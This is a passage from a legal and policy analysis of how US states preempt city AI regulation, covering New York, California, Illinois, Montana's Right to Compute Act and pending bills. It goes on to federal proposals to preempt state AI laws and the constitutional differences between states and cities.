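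The firm is right that New York's law does not mention local rules. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act has no preemption clause, so New York City keeps whatever power it already had, along with its hiring law, which concerns a different subject.

New York City could even try to regulate frontier developers. New York courts can infer field preemption from a comprehensive state scheme, so a developer would cite the Act's detailed duties and the single state office that administers them. The city would cite section 1424, which says the Act's duties add to those under "other law". It could also argue that New York copied much of California's law but left out the preemption clause, presumably on purpose. But California's law has both that clause and the same sentence about other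 duties, so section 1424 evidently doesn't rule out preemption.

Even if the city won that argument, individual rules could still conflict with the Act. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A city rule requiring a second report within 48 hours would add work without contradicting the Act. Requiring developers to publish those reports would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the Act exempts the reports from public records requests. A city also has little power over a company that trains its models elsewhere, so New York City would probably gain more by enforcing the hiring law better.

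The California and Illinois clauses are the easiest to defend of those examined here. They concern developers, for whom the case for uniform rules is strongest, and both states regulate what they bar cities from regulating. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. Illinois requires those reports within 72 hours and, from 2028, an annual independent audit of large developers.

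### The right to compute

Montana's governor signed the state's right to compute law on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to a law. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and analog tools.

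Millbrook, the invented city whose ordinance made landlords disclose AI screening and offer human review, shows how this differs from preemption. Under the Texas clause, a court would ask whether the ordinance regulates the use of AI, find that it does, and strike it down. A Montana court would have to examine what each part of the ordinance achieves:

- **Disclosure.** Millbrook could defend this as a way to prevent deception, which the Act lists as a compelling interest.
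- **Human review.** This is harder to defend. The Act does not list fair treatment of tenants, although its list is not exhaustive. Millbrook would also have to show that no lighter rule would work, such as letting applicants correct their data.
- **A ban on screening software**, if Millbrook went that far, would almost certainly fail.

The test might not apply to Millbrook. The Act's main sentence covers restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". That clause could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or it could limit the test to restrictions that do. On the second reading, the Act would add little, because Montana courts already apply strict scrutiny to laws that infringe fundamental rights. The Act's findings favor the first reading, since they apply the test to "any restrictions".

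Montana's Act protects only private computing, so Helena could bar its own police from using facial recognition, which a Texas city can do only at some legal risk. But Montana's law may be worse than Texas's for a city that wants to limit data centers. The Act counts infrastructure as a computational resource and applies its test to permits and conditions, so a developer could demand that a city justify a limit on data centers. The Act lists stopping nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest, which would help a city that objects to the noise, but would help less if the city simply preferred housing on the site.

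The test also applies to the state. A Montana agency that wanted to require bias audits would have to meet the same standard as a city, whereas TRAIGA's clause doesn't limit the Texas government's power to regulate AI. However, the Montana legislature can repeal the Act or override it with a later statute, so in practice the Act binds the legislature much less firmly than it binds cities and state agencies. The legislature declared in the Act's findings that the right already exists in the state constitution, but it can't amend the constitution by making findings. A constitutional amendment would bind the legislature as well as cities and agencies. New Hampshire legislators proposed one, CACR 6, but it failed.

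ALEC (2026) puts its model Right to Compute Act first in a toolkit of AI bills for state legislators. The act's protection extends to cloud services and data centers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit*. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) says such a law would attract entrepreneurs and investors.

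Supporters mainly argue that the government should have to show why a restriction is needed, and that someone who uses a computer lawfully should not have to persuade an official that it is harmless. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that putting the burden of proof on governments would make them address illegal conduct and "tangible, evidence-based threats" instead of regulating the tool. It denies that the bill would let AI companies get away with harmful conduct. That seems fair, because a right to use computers for lawful purposes doesn't legalize fraud.

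State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* argues that the leading laws keep safety rules where they are needed, often through risk management policies and human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure. It cites Montana as an example, but Montana's final Act requires only the risk management policy. A company that lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable policy, but it may do so after it starts using the system. An earlier version of the Act would also have required a way to shut the system down.

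In Route Fifty, Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, who denies that there is an absolute right to compute, compared AI rules to indoor smoking bans, which protect people who don't smoke. Supporters can reply that Montana's Act also lets governments protect other people, since it lists fraud and harmful deepfakes as compelling interests. But an indoor smoking ban might itself fail the Act's strict test, because a bar owner could propose ventilated smoking rooms as a less restrictive option. Many useful rules that protect other people can't be proven to be the narrowest way to do so.

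The requirement that a rule be "demonstrably" necessary is especially hard for new rules to meet, because a city would need the evidence before trying the rule. Even New York City, which began enforcing its hiring law in 2023, would struggle to prove that the law reduces bias. Under the same test, New York might never have passed the law that Connecticut later learned from, though one could argue that the test is working as intended because employers shouldn't bear the cost of a rule nobody can show to be useful.

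### Twelve bills in nine states

In late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center counted 12 AI bills in nine states that would limit local governments, four from 2025 and eight from 2026. It sorted most into right-to-compute bills, bills on foreign-run AI, and bills aimed specifically at local regulation. Two were moving forward and four had failed.

Five of the 12 are right-to-compute proposals, and the Center traces most of those to ALEC's model. New Hampshire's HB 1124 got furthest of those whose progress is clear. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) records a 15–0 committee vote and passage by the House on 11 March. On 14 May the Senate referred the bill to "interim study", which usually ends a bill's chances late in a two-year session. The advocacy group Cornerstone's bill tracker, *HB1124* (2026), counted 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favor. Such counts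 mostly reflect who bothers to write in, but these don't suggest much public demand for the right.

New Hampshire's other right to compute proposal, a constitutional amendment, failed. State Policy Network describes Ohio's HB 392 as pending and says it follows Montana's approach. The Center listed South Carolina's H 4657 and Virginia's HB 1521 but marked neither as moving or failed.

Georgia's SB 104 and two failed Florida bills, HB 1395 and SB 482, would stop local governments from using AI systems that foreign entities own or control. The Center likes the privacy protections but objects that the bills would prohibit even safe systems. The bills limit what a city may use itself, so they wouldn't affect its rules for private companies. The argument from expertise is fairly strong here, because a small town can do little to check whether a foreign company can see its residents' data.

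The Center classed two bills as preempting all local AI regulation. One, New Hampshire's HB 1725, has failed. The Center misdescribed the other, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5221*, which is a consumer privacy bill whose preemption clause covers only the processing of personal data. The clause would still void many local AI rules, including Millbrook's, because software that screens tenants processes their data. But it would not affect a rule on software that uses no personal data, such as a program that recommends rents from vacancy figures.

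HB 5221 would also give people rights in place of the local rules it removed. If a company used a profile of someone's data to make an important decision about them, that person could ask for the reason, correct the data and have the company reconsider the decision. This is much closer to Millbrook's human review than anything in TRAIGA. The bill had already stalled when the Center counted it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5221* (2026) shows that it went back to the House Rules Committee on 27 March.

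The total of 12 is a rough guide because the Center names only 11 of the bills, in eight states, and leaves out data center bills. Its list also excludes laws already in force, including the Texas law, which has the broadest clause of all. This was the first year the Center had tracked such bills, so it had no earlier count to support Route Fifty's headline that "more states" were looking to preempt local AI laws.

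Twelve is also small compared with the 109 AI laws that states had enacted by 1 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), so preempting cities has been a minor part of what state legislatures do about AI. The Local Solutions Support Center's *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026) counted nearly 850 bills on all subjects that the group considers abusive preemption, and did not discuss AI.

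### The enacted laws compared

| State | Subject preempted | Breadth | What replaces local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Use of AI systems | All local regulation, with no stated exceptions | A short list of bans, most of which depend on intent |
| California | Frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | Local measures adopted since 1 January 2025 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
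| Illinois | Frontier models | All local regulation of the models, but probably not of businesses that use them | Safety frameworks, incident reports and annual audits |
| New York | None stated | Courts could still infer preemption | Nothing, unless a court finds preemption; the state's frontier rules apply either way |
| Montana | None; a strict test for limits on private computing | State and local restrictions that fail the test | Risk policies for some AI in critical infrastructure |

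## Federal proposals to preempt the states

Congress can override state laws, much as a state can override its cities' rules, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have considered several ways to override state AI laws, but Congress has passed none of them. The first proposal would have banned nearly all state and local AI regulation, while the leading bills now would let states go further than the federal government.

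### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

The broadest proposal was section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill. As Hung (2026) explains in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, it would have barred any "state or political subdivision" for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Because it named political subdivisions, it would probably have suspended New York City's hiring law and San Francisco's ban on rent software along with state laws. It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, but it offered no federal rules to replace those it suspended. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, supporters cut the ban to five years in search of a compromise. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

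Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. In November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The National League of Cities opposed the plan, which it read as covering local as well as state authority. Congress left preemption out of the bill, and supporters never publicly settled how long preemption would last or what federal rules would come with it.

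Trump then acted without Congress through an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, describes it as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of a patchwork of state rules, which overstates what an executive order can do. An order instructs federal agencies, but only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized can displace a state law.

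According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order pressures states by creating a task force to challenge their AI laws and by restricting federal money, including broadband grants, for states that don't comply with the administration's policy. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

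The order also told officials to draft recommendations for a law preempting conflicting state rules, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists child safety, most rules on data center infrastructure, and a state government's own purchase and use of AI among the exceptions.

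The White House released those recommendations on 20 March 2026 as a four-page framework, which is not binding (Holland & Knight, 2026). It called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set one light national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The framework gave no end date for the preemption. States would keep their powers to protect children and prevent fraud, their zoning authority over AI infrastructure and their rules on their own use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*. The zoning exception would help a city only if its state has given it zoning power.

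Unlike these steps, the draft Great American AI Act came with substantial federal rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. It would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have enforced general laws and rules on how businesses offer and use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could have preempted the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws but not laws on companion chatbots.

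In exchange, frontier developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the federal government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers would also have had to publish safety frameworks and bring in licensed outside auditors every six months.

The preemption clause covered the development of any AI model, but the mandatory duties fell mainly on large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). A state rule on how a small company trains its hiring software would therefore have been preempted with no federal rule to replace it. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that many state laws require testing or documentation before a system is released in order to protect people once it is in use, so it is hard to say whether these laws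 regulate development or use.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause over the next seven weeks, according to Capitol Releases. Their new bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states and political subdivisions only from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) leaves unclear whether existing laws would survive. The word "new" suggests they would, but the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

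Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By December 2026, the leading proposals no longer preempted stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, adds that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

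This is partly because opinion in Washington changed. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Until then, the administration had dealt with AI risks mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Preemption could still return if Republicans demand it in exchange for their votes. None of the three proposals is law, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's new version.

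### The same argument one level up

The White House's complaint about fifty sets of rules is the same patchwork argument that states make against cities, and it is again strongest for rules on training models. But fifty sets of rules are far fewer than 19,000, so someone could reasonably object to a patchwork of city rules and still tolerate a patchwork of state rules.

Opponents of federal and state preemption both argue that governments closer to the people affected know more about them and can experiment. Hung argues that the ten-year ban would have ended the states' role as testing grounds. The article opens with Portland, Oregon, a city that restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Section 43201(c) would have suspended Portland's ordinance. Defending the states' autonomy helps cities only in states that let them regulate, and in Texas, section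 552.003 would void an ordinance like Portland's.

In its statement on the defense bill, the National League of Cities argued that local leaders should decide how far their communities embrace AI "and the data centers that support them". The League argued this "particularly in the absence of a comprehensive federal regulatory framework", so it objected partly to removing rules without replacing them. Section 43201(c) was the clearest example of this, while the three bills now before Congress largely avoid the objection.

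Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, criticized the June draft in a Roll Call report that ArcaMax reprinted, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The same test can be applied to states. California and Illinois pass it fairly easily because they regulate the developers they shield from local rules, while Texas fails because its list of bans is short.

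The later federal proposals would also have restricted states less than Texas restricts its cities. The March framework and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both let states govern their own use of AI, while Section 552.003 has no such exception for cities.

### The legal difference between a state and a city

States have constitutional arguments against Congress that cities do not have against their states. Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. Courts have inferred from this that Congress cannot "commandeer" a state by ordering it to pass a law or enforce a federal one. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress also cannot order a state not to pass a law, and struck down a federal statute that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. To preempt state law, a federal statute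 must regulate private parties, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them a right to act free of certain state rules.

Hung thinks the ten-year ban was open to challenge under the Tenth Amendment because it barred states from regulating AI at all. Its supporters could have replied that it gave companies a right to build and use AI without state interference. They might well have won, since the Court in *Murphy* used similar reasoning to explain why Congress can stop states from regulating airline prices. The June draft would have been safer from this challenge because it put federal duties on developers.

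A city cannot make this argument, because under *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* it has only the protection that state law provides. Cities are also politically weaker than states. Every US senator represents a state, and 99 of them voted to remove the ten-year ban. Austin's residents elect only a small share of the Texas Legislature, so members from elsewhere can outvote their delegation.

Federal minimum standards wouldn't protect cities from state preemption either. *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) concerned a federal statute that barred states from prohibiting "any entity" from offering telecommunications services. Missouri's cities argued that the statute protected them from a state law that barred them from offering those services. The Supreme Court disagreed, because it does not read a federal statute as limiting a state's power over its own cities unless Congress makes that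 clear. If the SAFE AI Act became law and let states adopt stronger rules, Texas could choose not to adopt any and still prohibit Austin from doing so.

### If federal law blocked TRAIGA

Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA, which preempts AI rules made by Texas cities, nine days before the Senate voted on section 43201(c). His signing statement anticipated that Congress might in turn bar states from enforcing AI laws.

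If section 43201(c) had passed, Texas could not have enforced TRAIGA's bans for ten years, but the Act's clause against local rules, section 552.003, would probably have survived. Federal preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, and Texas courts generally keep the parts of a statute that can work without the invalid parts. Section 552.003 can work alone because it does not refer to any duty elsewhere in the chapter. It also restricts cities rather than AI, so it may not have counted as a law "regulating" AI. A city could argue that legislators would never have removed local rules without supplying state ones, but it would have little to cite because the legislative record contains little discussion of the clause.

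Texans would then have had no AI-specific rules at any level, although general laws, such as federal protections against employment discrimination, would still have applied. The federal ban covered cities directly, so it would have blocked local rules even without the Texas clause. The clause would have mattered if Congress had exempted cities from the ban. In that case, New York City could have kept enforcing its hiring law, but the clause would have stopped Houston from passing one.

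The June 2026 draft would have let Texas keep more of its own law. The state could have enforced TRAIGA's bans against businesses that deploy AI, though probably not against companies for developing it. Cities would have fared worse, because the draft would also have barred local rules on AI development, which section 552.003 arguably does not preempt. Together, the draft and TRAIGA would have left Texas cities almost no power to regulate private companies' AI.

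A state is more likely to end up with no rules through the executive order, because it could promise not to enforce its AI law in order to get its broadband money. Only the Texas attorney general can bring a case under TRAIGA, so such a promise would leave the law's bans unenforced, while section 552.003 would still prevent cities from adopting their own rules. TRAIGA is an unlikely target because it requires little of companies, but a state with a stronger law and a similar clause would be at risk. The legislature could guard against this by adding one sentence that suspends the bar on local rules whenever the state cannot or does not enforce its own.

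### Are the states inconsistent?

A state that resists preemption by Congress while preempting its own cities looks hypocritical. The clearest example is Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote TRAIGA and objected to the federal moratorium.

Whether the charge of inconsistency is fair depends on why a state resists federal preemption. A state that relies on the Constitution doesn't contradict itself, because states and cities have different legal positions. But this argument only establishes who may decide, not that the Texas legislature will decide better than Austin's city council. A state that appeals to local knowledge and the value of experiments is harder to defend, because both arguments support city authority even more than state authority.

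Someone can consistently oppose both a federal ban on state AI rules and a city AI ordinance, and the best argument for doing so is that the state may be the right level of government for some AI rules. States license doctors and insurers, and their attorneys general have investigators that a small town could never afford. Congress has long left most insurance regulation to the states, so a rule on how insurers use AI to decide claims belongs more naturally with the state than with Congress or a city.

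The reply depends on the subject, though, and doesn't always favor the state. It favors Congress on the training of frontier models. California and Illinois can defend their laws as the best available while Congress has none, but their objection to an equally effective federal law would be weaker. The reply favors the city on apartment rents and police cameras. TRAIGA's clause fits this reasoning badly because it covers the uses best suited to local control and may not cover development, which is the least suited to it.

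Capriglione worried that a federal moratorium might stop cities from approving data centers. This was a sensible argument about scale, and it would also have justified exceptions in TRAIGA for local rules on a city's housing market and its own police.
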